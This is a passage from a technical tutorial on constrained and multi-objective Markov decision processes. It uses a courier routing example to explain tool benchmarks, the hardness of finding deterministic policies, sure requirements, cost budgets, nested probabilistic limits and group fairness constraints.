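| Frequency of a time to collision below 14.5 s | 0.035 | 0.0377 |
| Frequency of a headway below 4.0 s | 0.22 | 0.2189 |
| Probability of leaving the lane | 0.169 | 0.1720 |

Which point is nearest depends on the units. If the courier wants a failure probability of 0.1 and a cost of 4, minimising the squared distance gives a short-route probability of about 0.50, because deviations in cost are numerically much larger than deviations in probability. Measuring failure in per cent changes the answer to about 0.45. Squared distance also penalises values that are better than required, such as the headway figure in the table. A designer can avoid this by squaring only the excess over each threshold, which keeps the function convex, but choosing the units still requires a judgement about what matters.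 Any quantity that must not exceed its limit belongs among the hard constraints.

### Model sizes, run times and tools

Forejt and colleagues implemented their method in PRISM and compared it with an earlier implementation based on linear programming, using a 2.66 GHz computer with 8 GB of memory. The table shows some of their times for numerical queries with two objectives.

| Model | States | Linear program | Weighted value iteration |
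|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocol | 61,017 | 144 s | 0.87 s |
| Consensus protocol | 181,129 | out of memory | 2.83 s |
| Team formation | 96,665 | 11.6 s | 1.08 s |
| Team formation | 907,993 | out of memory | 5.66 s |
| Task scheduler | 31,965 | 59.2 s | 6.10 s |
| Task scheduler | 2,457,510 | out of memory | 3,939 s |

Computing Pareto curves took only a little longer with two objectives. With three objectives, the curve for the largest team formation model needed 57 points and took 142 seconds, compared with 6 points and 13 seconds for two.

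Quatmann and Katoen's experiments suggest that a better linear-programming solver would not close the gap, at least for long-run averages. They compared their implementation in Storm, another program for analysing MDPs, with MultiGain, an extension of PRISM that they ran with the commercial solver Gurobi. On a model with about 30,000 states, Storm computed a Pareto curve in 3.7 seconds, while MultiGain took 859 seconds. The difference was slight on the smallest models.

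The tools differ in what they support. The entries for Storm and MultiGain describe the versions of 2020.

| Tool | Method | Multi-objective queries |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | linear program or weighted value iteration | all three kinds, including temporal logic; Pareto curves only by value iteration |
| Storm | linear program or weighted value iteration | all three kinds, including long-run averages mixed with totals, but not temporal logic |
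| MultiGain | linear program | all three kinds for long-run averages; Pareto curves with two objectives only |
| MOPMC | weighted policy and value iteration, optionally on a graphics processor | achievability and convex queries |

Su and colleagues wrote the tool MOPMC for convex queries. They compared it with Storm and PRISM on achievability queries, using a team formation model with 907,993 states and stopping any run that reached 1,000 seconds.

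| Objectives | Storm | PRISM | MOPMC, processor only | MOPMC, with graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.60 s | timeout | 5.19 s | 5.38 s |
| 7 | 23.0 s | timeout | 9.93 s | 7.66 s |
| 10 | timeout | timeout | 16.0 s | 12.8 s |

PRISM's timeouts contrast with the 5.66 seconds reported in 2012. The two experiments used different kinds of query and may have timed different parts of the work, so the timeouts don't show that PRISM can't handle the model. For two objectives, Storm and MOPMC perform similarly.

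The number of objectives now seems to affect solving time more than the number of states does. On a model that Su and colleagues designed to vary the number of objectives, Storm took 0.8 seconds with six objectives and 151 seconds with nine, and it timed out with ten. PRISM solved the version with 100 objectives in 50 seconds, and MOPMC solved it in 2.2 seconds using a graphics processor. Quatmann and Katoen had earlier found that Storm needed 109 seconds for a model with only 945 states and four objectives, which they attributed partly to a naive implementation of the geometry.

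Convex queries usually take longer. On a switch model with 1.9 million states, MOPMC took 92 seconds with a graphics processor and 741 without one. MOPMC stops after at most 200 rounds, and several runs reached that cap. The proof that the result is within $\varepsilon$ of the best score applies only when the algorithm meets its own stopping rule, so a run that reaches the cap needs separate checks of its policy and the remaining gap.

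## Policies without random choices, and requirements that every run must meet

The courier's lowest-cost policy under a failure limit of 0.1 takes the short route with probability 4/9, so it needs a random number every morning, which some operators will not accept. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, point out that random choices make behaviour hard to reproduce and therefore to debug. They also note that such choices are unpopular in medicine and in product design, where every copy should be the same. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

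### The price of a deterministic policy

Randomisation never helps with a single objective, but with two limits a mixture may meet both even though each of its parts breaks one. Without a coin, the courier has only two policies, and the price of determinism depends heavily on the failure limit:

| Failure limit | Lowest expected cost, randomised | Lowest expected cost, deterministic |
|---|---|---|
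| 0.02 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 4.22 | 6 |
| 0.19 | 2.22 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2 |

A policy without random choices has a lower average cost if it can observe some randomness in the system itself. Suppose that each parcel carries one of nine equally common stickers. A courier who takes the short route for four of the nine stickers uses it with probability exactly 4/9, at an average cost of 4.22, without choosing at random.

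A deterministic policy with memory can sometimes use such randomness. At the jammed gate with a failure limit of 0.1, forcing once and then taking the detour matches the best randomised policy's cost of 2.2. Without memory, a deterministic courier would always have to take the detour, at a cost of 3. With a failure limit of 0.12, the deterministic courier's cost stays at 2.2, because a second attempt would raise the failure probability to 0.14, but a randomised policy lowers the expected cost to 2.04. Memory doesn't help at the depot, because nothing random happens before the only decision.

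Delgrange and colleagues give an example in which a deterministic policy needs $k$ memory states to reach one target with probability $0.5^k$ and another target otherwise. The memory needed therefore depends on the values to be achieved as well as on the model. To search for policies with at most $K$ memory states, they make $K$ copies of each state and let every action also choose the next memory state. A memoryless policy in the larger model is then a policy with memory in the original. In a polling system benchmark, they found noticeably better policies with two memory states and a single switch between them.

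### Why the search is hard

Randomised policies take polynomial time to compute when the number of objectives is fixed. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for memoryless deterministic policies, even with two objectives. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore also solve many other problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm.

Their proof uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. Their model has two destinations, but the same idea works with the courier's cost and failure probability. Suppose there are four stickers, with probabilities 5/40, 8/40, 13/40 and 14/40, and the policy must fix one route for each. If the stickers assigned to the short route have total probability $p$, the failure probability is $0.02 + 0.18p$ and the expected cost is $6 - 4p$, as before. A failure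 limit of 0.1055 requires $p \leq 19/40$, and a cost limit of 4.1 requires $p \geq 19/40$. Choosing a policy that meets both limits therefore means finding numbers among 5, 8, 13 and 14 that add up to exactly 19. Here 5 and 14 work, but with hundreds of large numbers the search can be very hard. A randomised policy needs no search, because it can take the short route with probability 19/40 whatever the sticker.

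The problem remains difficult even if policies can use memory, but if there is only one limit, allowing a small loss in cost removes the difficulty. For a fixed number of steps, McMahan's algorithm finds a deterministic policy that meets the limit and has a cost as close as desired to that of the best one, in time polynomial in the model size and in $1/\varepsilon$. Whether this was possible had been an open question for nearly 25 years. The limit can be on the probability of failure, because this equals the expected number of entries into a bad state.

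For each state and each cost allowance, the algorithm looks for the lowest failure probability that a policy can achieve without exceeding the allowance on average. The policy chooses an action and an allowance for each possible next state. The action's cost plus the average of these allowances must not exceed the current allowance. In the sticker example, each sticker gets an allowance of 2 or 6. Choosing the best combination is a knapsack problem, which the algorithm solves approximately by going through the next states one at a time and rounding the allowances. Rounding can slightly increase the policy's cost, but it can't make the policy violate the failure limit. The method doesn't extend to several limits of this kind. McMahan cites proofs that no efficient approximation exists for that case unless standard assumptions in complexity theory fail.

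### The mixed-integer program

To solve the problem for memoryless deterministic policies, Delgrange and colleagues add yes-or-no variables to the linear program. The variable $b(s,a)$ is 1 if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\sum_{a \in A(s)} b(s,a) = 1, \qquad b(s,a) \in \{0,1\}, \qquad 0 \leq y(s,a) \leq V_s\, b(s,a).$$

Here $V_s$ is an upper bound on the expected number of visits to $s$. If $b(s,a) = 0$, the count $y(s,a)$ must be 0, so only the chosen action can have a positive count. The flow equations and the limits do not change.

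At the jammed gate, $V_s = 5/3$ is large enough. If $b_{\text{force}} = 1$, the detour has a count of 0 and the flow equation gives $y_{\text{force}} = 5/3$, so the failure probability is 1/6, above the limit of 0.1. The only remaining choice is $b_{\text{detour}} = 1$, at a cost of 3. With more states, the solver first allows fractional values of $b$, which gives the cost of the best randomised policy as a lower bound. It then fixes some variables at 0 or 1 and uses the resulting bounds to discard groups of policies. Enumerating every policy would be infeasible, since the models in the experiments often had more than $10^{10{,}000}$ memoryless deterministic policies.

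This encoding requires every objective to be a total over the whole run, which was possible in almost all the benchmarks. A more general encoding uses separate variables for each objective, but it was slower on nearly every model and often timed out. If a policy can stay in part of the model forever, both encodings need extra constraints to detect this.

Weighted sums no longer find the whole Pareto curve when policies must be deterministic. Suppose the courier gets a third route with a failure probability of 0.09 and a cost of 5. A mixture of the old routes with the same failure probability costs only 4.44, so no choice of weights selects the third route. But under a failure limit of 0.1, the third route has the lowest cost of any deterministic policy. Delgrange and colleagues therefore divide the space of possible values into regions and solve a mixed-integer program for each, until every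 unresolved region is within a chosen tolerance.

The method is implemented in Storm and uses the solver Gurobi. Each run had a limit of two hours on eight processor cores. The tolerances in the table are percentages of each objective's range, and large state counts are approximate.

| Model | Objectives | States | Time at 1% | Points found at 1% | Time at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 2 | 20,000 | 110 s | 47 | 417 s |
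| Drone | 2 | 200,000 | 400 s | 39 | 5,799 s |
| Power manager | 2 | 1,272 | 17 s | 37 | 315 s |
| Power manager | 2 | 1,696 | 82 s | 30 | timeout |
| Team formation | 2 | 1,847 | 2 s | 5 | 2 s |
| Team formation | 3 | 1,847 | 165 s | 15 | 166 s |
| Team formation | 3 | 10,000 | timeout | – | timeout |
| Job scheduling | 3 | 117 | 2,042 s | 76 | timeout |

The number of states does not predict the running time well, as the job scheduling model took 34 minutes with only 117 states. Forejt and colleagues, who allowed randomisation, had computed a three-objective curve for a team formation model far larger than the one that timed out here. Storm used exact arithmetic to check every policy it found, so the points are achievable, but rounding errors in Gurobi may have caused it to miss better ones.

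### Logical requirements on every run

A deterministic policy makes the choices predictable, but the outcomes still vary, so the designer must separately state any requirement that every run has to meet.

The easiest requirement to handle is that no run may enter a bad state. The designer deletes every action that could lead to a bad state, marks any state with no remaining actions as bad, and repeats this until nothing changes. If the initial state is not marked bad, ordinary value iteration finds the lowest-cost policy that uses only the remaining actions, and that policy is memoryless and deterministic.

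Requirements that something must eventually happen are harder, because meeting them on every run is stricter than meeting them with probability 1. A courier who leaves the depot with probability 0.5 each day will eventually leave with probability 1, but on one possible run, which has probability zero, the courier stays forever. Berthon, Katoen and Winkler (2024), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives*, explain that one can check whether a requirement holds on every run by replacing chance with an adversary. The result depends only on which outcomes are possible, so errors in their probabilities don't affect it.

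Omega-regular requirements are the properties of infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise, such as "the parcel eventually arrives" or "the robot returns to its charger again and again". Under such a requirement, there may be no best policy. Suppose the courier has a perfectly reliable route that costs 2, may wait at the depot at no cost, and must deliver eventually. With a discount factor of 0.9, leaving after $k$ days has a discounted cost of $2 \times 0.9^k$. Waiting one more day always lowers the cost, but waiting for ever breaks the requirement, so the cost can get arbitrarily close to 0 but never reach it.

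Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, show how to compute in polynomial time a policy within any $\varepsilon$ of the best discounted value when the requirement must hold with probability 1. They first remove the states from which no policy can guarantee this. In the remaining model, they compute one policy that optimises only the discounted value and another that meets the requirement. The final policy follows the first for $k$ steps and then switches permanently to the second. If no step costs more than $c_{\max}$, the switch adds at most $\gamma^k c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ to the discounted cost, so a large enough $k$ makes the loss negligible. For the courier, $k = 29$ brings the cost below 0.1. A memoryless randomised policy also works, such as leaving with a very small probability each day. Both policies put off the delivery because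 later costs are discounted more, so an operator who cares when the parcel arrives should set a deadline.

For models too large to solve directly, Zeitler and colleagues use reinforcement learning with a large penalty for runs that miss the requirement. In three simulated aircraft tasks, one learning algorithm with this penalty found policies that succeeded in every test episode. Without the part of the penalty for missing the requirement, its policies succeeded in 2, 20 and 0 per cent of episodes. Success in every test episode doesn't prove that every run will succeed.

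Memory matters much more when the objective is a long-run average. Almagor, Kupferman and Velner (2016), in *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis*, minimise expected average cost under an omega-regular requirement on every run. One of their applications is a controller that reads as few sensors as possible while always meeting its specification. Their counterexample is equivalent to a machine that costs 1 per step and must pass inspections infinitely often. It passes each inspection with probability 0.5. The operator can also switch permanently to a mode that always meets the requirement but costs 10 per step.

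An operator who simply keeps trying will pass infinitely many inspections with probability 1, but on some possible runs every attempt fails from some point on. A policy that covers those runs must switch to the expensive mode after enough failures in a row. Suppose it allows $m+1$ failures before the first success, $m+2$ before the second, and so on. The probability that it ever switches is then at most

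$$2^{-(m+1)} + 2^{-(m+2)} + \dots = 2^{-m}.$$

If the pauses between inspections also keep growing, the share of time spent on inspections tends to zero, and the expected average cost is at most $1 + 9 \times 2^{-m}$. A large enough $m$ therefore brings the cost as close to 1 as desired, but no policy attains 1, because a policy that never switches breaks the requirement on some run.

A policy with finite memory can't keep raising the number of attempts. Its chance of switching in each round never falls below some fixed positive value, so it eventually switches with probability 1, and its long-run average is 10. This matters less in practice than it might appear from the figures, because a policy that always allows 40 failures takes about a trillion rounds on average to switch. Almagor and colleagues give algorithms for computing the limit for all policies and the limit for those with finite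 memory. Both problems are in NP ∩ coNP, the same complexity class as checking the logical requirement alone.

Designers can also combine a requirement on every run with one that has a probability threshold. *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Berthon, Randour and Raskin, 2017) explains that this is harder than combining two averages, because a policy can later make up for a bad stretch in an average, but not for breaking a logical requirement infinitely often. The paper shows that finite memory is enough if the threshold requirement is to reach a target, but two general omega-regular requirements may need infinite memory.

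Whether a threshold is strict can matter when there are several targets. Berthon, Katoen and Winkler give the example of a game show in which a contestant rolls a die, wins a bike with probability 0.5 and otherwise rolls again, but must stop after some fixed number of rolls. With a limit of $k$ rolls, the chance of winning a bike is $1 - 2^{-k}$, so every threshold below 1 is achievable but 1 is not. Their method for strict thresholds has the same complexity as checking the logical requirement alone, while their method for non-strict thresholds takes exponential time.

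### A cost budget for every run

Limiting the cost of every run, like meeting a percentile requirement, involves adding the accumulated cost to the state. If costs are whole numbers and the limit is $B$, each state splits into $B + 1$ copies, one for each total from 0 to $B$. Totals above $B$ need no copy because no run may exceed the limit.

The designer also needs to know the smallest amount that is certain to be enough from each state:

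$$m(s) = \min_{a \in A(s)} \Big[ c(s,a) + \max_{s' :\, \delta(s,a)(s') > 0} m(s') \Big].$$

At the jammed gate $m = 3$, because forcing costs 1 and may leave the courier where they started, while the detour always works. No policy can meet a budget below 3. Otherwise, the courier may take an action only if the amount already spent, its cost and the largest $m(s')$ among the possible next states together fit within the budget. Value iteration then finds the cheapest policy that uses only these actions:

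| Budget per run | Cheapest policy | Expected cost | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | detour at once | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | force once, then detour | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | force up to twice, then detour | 1.88 | 0.14 |
| none | always force | 1.67 | 0.167 |

All of these policies are deterministic, because the budget only removes actions and leaves a single objective. If the failure probability must also stay within a limit, the linear program can be solved on the larger model, but the resulting policy may choose actions at random.

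The difficulty is the size of the model. With a budget of 5 euros and costs in cents, each state needs 501 copies, and each extra digit in the budget multiplies that number by about ten. McMahan notes that finding the best deterministic policy under a budget is NP-hard, as is finding any feasible one under two budgets, such as money and time. For a single budget, feasibility is easy to check by computing $m$, and McMahan's approximation algorithm applies again. It rounds the expected value that the policy still has to achieve rather than the amount spent, so the rounding can't cause a run to exceed the budget. The algorithm also covers budgets that must hold at every step, which matters when later steps can restore part of the budget, as when a robot recharges its battery.

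### Limits on future risk

A limit on the probability of failure applies to the risk at the start of a run, so a policy can meet it and still sometimes lead to a state where failure is almost certain. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express a stricter requirement by nesting one probability inside another, such as "with probability at least 7/12, the system visits only states from which it avoids failure with probability at least 7/12."

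Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Path-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, had already shown how to maximise a discounted reward under PCTL limits without nesting by solving a series of linear programs. Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, handle nested limits. In their example with this requirement, the safest action is the wrong one. Action A leads with equal probability to a perfectly safe state or to one with a failure probability of 1/2. Action B leads to a perfectly safe state with probability 2/3 and to certain failure with probability 1/3.

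| Action | Probability of avoiding failure | Probability of avoiding high-risk states |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| B | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Only B meets the requirement, although it fails more often.

Their method replaces the requirement on the whole system with conditions on single steps. Each state carries promises about the future. A flag $\mu$ is 1 if the policy promises that a statement holds in the current state, and a number $\nu$ is a promised lower bound on a probability. Whenever the policy acts, it also chooses promises for every possible next state, much as McMahan's algorithm hands out allowances. For the probability that a statement $\Phi$ always holds, the local condition is

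$$\nu(s) \leq \mu_{\Phi}(s) \sum_{a \in A(s)} \pi(s)(a) \sum_{s' \in S} \delta(s,a)(s')\, \nu(s').$$

If $\Phi$ requires some probability to be at least $p$, its flag may be 1 only when the promise for that probability is at least $p$.

These conditions guarantee the whole requirement. The promise must be 0 in any state where $\Phi$ fails, and in every other state the average promise at the next step is at least as large as the current one. Since no promise exceeds 1, the share of runs on which $\Phi$ has always held is at least the initial promise after any number of steps. The same bound therefore applies to the share of runs on which $\Phi$ holds forever.

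For action B, the promised probability of avoiding failure can be 1 in the safe state and 0 in the bad one, so it can be 2/3 at the start. This is above 7/12, so the flag can be 1 at the start and in the safe state, but not in the bad one. The promise for the outer probability is then also $2/3 \times 1 + 1/3 \times 0 = 2/3$, which meets the requirement.

Ohlmann and colleagues prove this principle for the whole safe fragment of PCTL, in which any violation shows up after finitely many steps. Their algorithm covers a smaller fragment without "or" and "next". It starts from states where a policy can keep the basic conditions true forever, then works backwards to find which combinations of guarantees a policy can meet from each state. Once a combination at the initial state meets the requirement, the algorithm returns a policy, which may use memory and randomisation. If some policy could meet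 slightly stricter thresholds, the algorithm will find a policy for the original ones. If no policy exists, the algorithm as published keeps running, so unlike the linear program it can't prove a requirement infeasible. It also doesn't minimise cost.

The algorithm was tested on a simulated robot crossing slippery ground, on grids of 7 by 7 and 9 by 10 cells. On the smaller grid, its policy sent the robot through the corridor with the higher average risk of reaching an unsafe edge, because the robot was less likely to enter a high-risk state there. The paper reports no running times, so it is unclear how well the method would work on larger models.

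## Adding group fairness to the limits on a policy

A limit on the overall failure probability doesn't control how failures are divided between groups. Suppose the courier now serves two equally likely districts. District A has the roads described so far. In district B, the short route costs 2 and fails with probability 0.08, while the long route costs 6 and fails with probability 0.04. The lowest-cost policy with an overall failure probability of at most 0.1 loses 12 per cent of the parcels for A and 8 per cent of those for B, so three out of five lost parcels were meant for A.

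A group fairness constraint limits how far such a statistic may differ between groups. Demographic parity requires the groups to receive the favourable outcome at equal or nearly equal rates. Equal opportunity requires this only for people who qualify for the outcome, such as loan applicants who are likely to repay. Both definitions come from supervised learning, where each person receives a single decision. *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) extends them to MDPs because a decision can change a person's later prospects. For example, a refused applicant may turn to more expensive credit and become less able to repay.

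Their definitions separate the decision-maker's interests from those of the people affected. The bank wants profit and the applicant wants a loan, so the model needs a second function $g(s,a)$ for the benefit to the individual. Let $G_z$ be the expected total benefit to a member of group $z$ over a run. Demographic parity with tolerance $\varepsilon$ is then

$$|G_1 - G_2| \leq \varepsilon.$$

Equal opportunity uses the same inequality but computes each $G_z$ only over people who are qualified at the start. In the courier example, the benefit is a delivery, and the gap between delivery rates equals the gap between failure probabilities.

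### The cost of parity for the courier

Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of taking the short route in each district. Then

$$f_A = 0.02 + 0.18p_A, \qquad f_B = 0.04 + 0.04p_B, \qquad \text{expected cost} = 6 - 2p_A - 2p_B,$$

and the overall failure probability is the average of $f_A$ and $f_B$. The short route saves 4 in either district, but it adds much less risk in B. The courier therefore always takes it in B and uses the remaining risk in A. Without a parity limit this gives $p_A = 5/9$ and an expected cost of $26/9 \approx 2.89$.

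The failure gap is then 0.04. Limiting the gap to 0.02 requires the failure probability in A to fall to 0.10, which gives $p_A = 4/9$ and an expected cost of $28/9 \approx 3.11$. The overall failure probability drops to 0.09, so the limit on it no longer affects the solution. Each further reduction of 0.01 in the gap adds 0.11 to the expected cost, which reaches 3.33 at exact parity.

Here parity helps A without harming B, but the constraint doesn't guarantee this. A policy that loses every parcel also satisfies parity, which is a reason to keep the failure limit as well.

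A deterministic courier has only four policies:

| Route in A | Route in B | Overall failure | Gap | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | short | 0.14 | 0.12 | 2 |
| short | long | 0.12 | 0.16 | 4 |
| long | short | 0.05 | 0.06 | 4 |
| long | long | 0.03 | 0.02 | 6 |

With a permitted gap of 0.02, only the last policy meets both limits, and its cost is almost twice that of the best randomised policy. With a permitted gap of 0.01, no deterministic policy meets both limits, but a randomised policy still can, at a cost of 3.22.

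### When the constraint is linear

Parity fits into the linear program for expected visits if the size of each group doesn't depend on the policy. Let $T_z$ be the set of non-end states that belong to group $z$, and let $p_z$ be the probability that a run starts in that group. If nobody changes group, then

$$G_z = \frac{1}{p_z} \sum_{s \in T_z} \sum_{a \in A(s)} g(s,a)\, y(s,a).$$

Since $p_z$ is a fixed number, $G_z$ is linear in the counts $y(s,a)$, and the parity limit becomes two linear inequalities. For many groups, adding one variable $c$ and requiring $c \leq G_z \leq c + \varepsilon$ for every group is simpler. Wen and colleagues use such a variable for exact parity, with discounted counts. They prove that their program finds an optimal fair policy whenever a fair policy exists, and it runs in polynomial time.

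A model is separable if actions never change anyone's group. Where people can move between groups, the designer can include each person's starting group in the state, which restores the linear form but adds states. Equal opportunity works the same way if it concerns people who were qualified at the start, because their share of the population is also fixed.

The difficulty arises when the policy changes the size of the group being measured. Suppose a lender wants equal acceptance rates across groups among people who are qualified next year, and its decisions this year affect who will be qualified. The table shows two possible policies, with 100 people in each group.

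| Policy | Group 1: accepted / qualified | Group 2: accepted / qualified |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50 / 50 | 100 / 100 |
| Y | 50 / 100 | 50 / 100 |
| Fair coin between X and Y | 50 / 75 | 75 / 100 |

Policy X accepts every qualified person and policy Y accepts half of them in each group, so both are fair. But choosing between them by coin toss is unfair, because the acceptance rates calculated from the expected numbers are 67 per cent for one group and 75 per cent for the other. The set of fair policies therefore isn't convex, and a linear program can't describe it.

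The rate in each group is a ratio $N_z / D_z$, where both $N_z$ and $D_z$ depend on the policy. Equal rates require $N_1 D_2 = N_2 D_1$, which is quadratic in the counts. If there is only one ratio per group, one can fix a common rate $c$ and require $c D_z \leq N_z \leq (c + \varepsilon) D_z$, which is linear. Trying a hundred values of $c$ means solving a hundred linear programs. But with a separate ratio at each of 20 steps, the same grid would have $100^{20}$ combinations.

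*Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) studies a problem of this kind. Each person has visible features and a hidden qualification, both of which can change after every decision, and qualified people in every group must be accepted at the same rate at each step. The resulting programs have quadratic constraints and are NP-hard in general, so Deng and colleagues solve relaxed versions with Gurobi. Their program for demographic parity is also quadratic, even though a group's overall acceptance rate is linear in the counts. This is probably because the policy can't see who is qualified, so it must give the same action probabilities to qualified and unqualified people with the same features, and these probabilities are ratios of counts.

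### Fair policies that don't exist or need randomisation

Wen and colleagues prove that some MDPs have no policy that satisfies demographic parity, and that in others the best fair policy must be randomised.

Their example has a majority and a minority group and a discount factor of 1/2. Members of the majority receive a benefit of 1 at every step after the first, whatever the policy does. Values are scaled so that a constant benefit of 1 is worth 1, which makes the majority's benefit worth 1/2. For the minority, the policy chooses once, at the start, between a state with no benefit, worth 0, and a state with a benefit of 2 per step, worth 1. Neither equals 1/2, so no deterministic policy is fair, but a policy that chooses each state with probability 1/2 is. If the second state's benefit were also 0, the minority would receive nothing under any policy, so no fair policy would exist.

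A fair policy always exists if the benefit depends only on the action, for example if every loan counts as equally good for the applicant. A policy that ignores the state and gives every applicant a loan with the same probability treats both groups alike on average, though it may be bad for the bank.

The choice of benefit can therefore decide whether parity is feasible. If the courier's customers care about getting the careful, long route, any rule that uses it equally often in both districts is fair. If they care about deliveries, parity is feasible because the achievable failure probabilities, 0.02 to 0.20 in A and 0.04 to 0.08 in B, overlap. If every route in B failed with probability at least 0.25, the gap would be at least 0.05. The two benefits can also conflict. The policy that costs 3.11 keeps the failure gap at 0.02 by sending five-ninths of A's parcels, and none of B's, by the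 long route.

### The loan simulation

Wen and colleagues used a simulated bank to test the effect of feedback. The bank represents its belief about each applicant's probability of repayment with two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A repaid loan adds 1 to $\alpha$ and a default adds 1 to $\beta$. A refusal adds a fixed amount $\tau$ to $\beta$, because it may damage the applicant's finances. The bank's reward is expected profit minus a penalty for risk. The starting beliefs and the group shares came from US credit-score data, with white applicants as the majority and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants as the minority.

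This model has infinitely many states, so the linear program doesn't apply. The authors used a constrained cross-entropy method instead, which searches over the parameters of a policy:

1. Draw a batch of policies from a probability distribution over the parameters.
2. Simulate each policy and estimate its reward and the gap between the groups.
3. If enough policies meet the parity limit, keep those among them with the highest reward. Otherwise, keep those with the smallest gaps.
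4. Shift the distribution towards the policies kept, and repeat.

The search compares the estimated gap with a slightly tighter limit to allow for sampling error. Unlike the linear program, it can stop at a policy that is only locally optimal.

Three other policies served as comparisons. The race-blind policy had no parity constraint and didn't use the applicant's group. The "optimistic" policy satisfied parity on the assumption that decisions never change the population, as in supervised learning. The "conservative" policy had to remain fair however the population changed, which here meant giving everyone the same chance of a loan. The permitted gap was 0.1.

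| Policy | Reward (parity) | Gap (parity) | Reward (equal opportunity) | Gap (equal opportunity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | 10.43 | 0.42 | 10.43 | 0.37 |
| Optimistic | 10.41 | 0.14 | 10.43 | 0.11 |
| Accounts for feedback | 10.40 | 0.10 | 10.43 | 0.10 |
| Conservative | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |

Ignoring race clearly did not produce parity. The bank gave up only about 0.3 per cent of its reward to reduce the gap from 0.42 to 0.10. Most of that improvement came from having a parity constraint at all. Modelling feedback reduced the gap only from 0.14 to 0.10, or from 0.11 to 0.10 for equal opportunity. Wen and colleagues take the results as evidence that feedback matters, and the optimistic policy does break the limit. They chose the strength of the feedback by hand because they lacked data over time, so the simulation can't show how large the effect would be at a real bank.

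### Comparing probabilities with each other

Parity compares two probabilities with each other, whereas the limits in earlier sections compare one probability with a fixed number, such as 0.1. In *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability*, Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2025) study a more general class of properties, which compare a weighted sum of probabilities with a constant. Each probability may have its own start state, set of target states and policy. For the courier, the weighted sum is $f_A - f_B$ and the constant is 0.

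Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Separate the start states. A policy with memory can remember where it started and behave differently in each case, so each start state becomes a separate problem.
2. Record the targets already reached. Each state splits into copies, one for every set of targets that the run may have visited.
3. Turn probabilities into rewards. The first visit to a target earns its weight, which may be negative. The expected total reward is then the weighted sum of the probabilities, and standard methods find its maximum and minimum.
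4. Add up the minima and the maxima over the start states. Approximate equality is feasible exactly when the constant lies between the total minimum minus $\varepsilon$ and the total maximum plus $\varepsilon$.

For the courier, $f_A$ ranges from 0.02 to 0.20 and $-f_B$ from $-0.08$ to $-0.04$. The difference therefore ranges from $-0.06$ to 0.16, and exact parity is feasible because 0 lies in between. To obtain it, the algorithm mixes the two extreme policies. "Long in A, short in B" has a difference of $-0.06$ and "short in A, long in B" has 0.16. Picking the first with probability 8/11 gives

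$$\tfrac{8}{11} \times (-0.06) + \tfrac{3}{11} \times 0.16 = 0,$$

and both districts then have a failure probability of about 0.069. This policy costs 4, compared with 3.33 for the cheapest policy with exact parity, because the algorithm looks only for a policy that satisfies the comparison.

We can also use the same two numbers to check whether every policy is fair. The courier's worst gap is 0.16, so if the tolerance were 0.2, any controller's routes would be fair without a constraint.

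The second step can make the model much larger, because $m$ different targets give up to $2^m$ copies of each state. With no bound on $m$, the problem is PSPACE-hard and the algorithm takes exponential time. The algorithm takes polynomial time if $m$ is fixed, or if the system never leaves a target after reaching it, as with the courier's end states. Two-group parity can therefore be handled in polynomial time for policies that may use memory and randomisation.

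### Hardness without memory or randomisation

Comparing two probabilities takes polynomial time in all nine cases for general policies. Gerlach and colleagues found the following complexity for memoryless deterministic policies.

| Setting | Equal | Within $\varepsilon$ | Greater, or more than $\varepsilon$ apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, one start state | strongly NP-complete | NP-complete | in NP; polynomial if the system never leaves a target |
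| One policy, two start states | strongly NP-complete | NP-complete | in NP |
| Two policies, two start states | strongly NP-complete | NP-complete | polynomial |

"Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even when all the numbers in the model are small. The subset-sum argument for the courier's stickers depended on large numbers, so this result needs a different proof. The proof uses the Hamiltonian path problem, which is the problem of deciding whether some route through a network visits each of its $n$ points exactly once.

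In the proof's model, a run starts with a coin toss. On heads, the policy moves through the network from a given point. Each move ends the run with probability 1/2, and at any point the policy may stop and go to a target $a$. On tails, the run follows a fixed chain that makes the total probability of reaching another target $b$ exactly $2^{-n}$. A memoryless deterministic policy that returns to a point repeats the same cycle and never reaches $a$. If it visits $k$ different points and then stops, it reaches $a$ with probability $2^{-k}$. The probabilities of reaching $a$ and $b$ are therefore equal only if $k = n$, which means the policy follows a Hamiltonian path.

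A randomised policy doesn't have to solve the puzzle. At the first point, it can go straight to $a$ with a suitable probability and otherwise never stop there. The hardness proof for approximate equality uses a tolerance below $2^{-(n+1)}$, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard for a fixed tolerance such as 0.02.

Some comparisons are also feasible only for policies with memory. In another example from the paper, runs from two start states pass through the same decision point and have the same target. A memoryless policy reaches the target with the same probability from both start states. A policy that remembers the start state can choose a different action for each, so the probabilities differ. Checking only memoryless policies could therefore make a system look fair even though a controller with memory can discriminate.

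### Benchmarks and several comparisons at once

Gerlach and colleagues implemented the algorithm on top of Storm. They compared it with HyperProb and HyperPAYNT, two tools for a more general class of properties that relate several executions of a system. They ran the tests with a one-hour time limit on one core of a laptop with 16 GB of memory.

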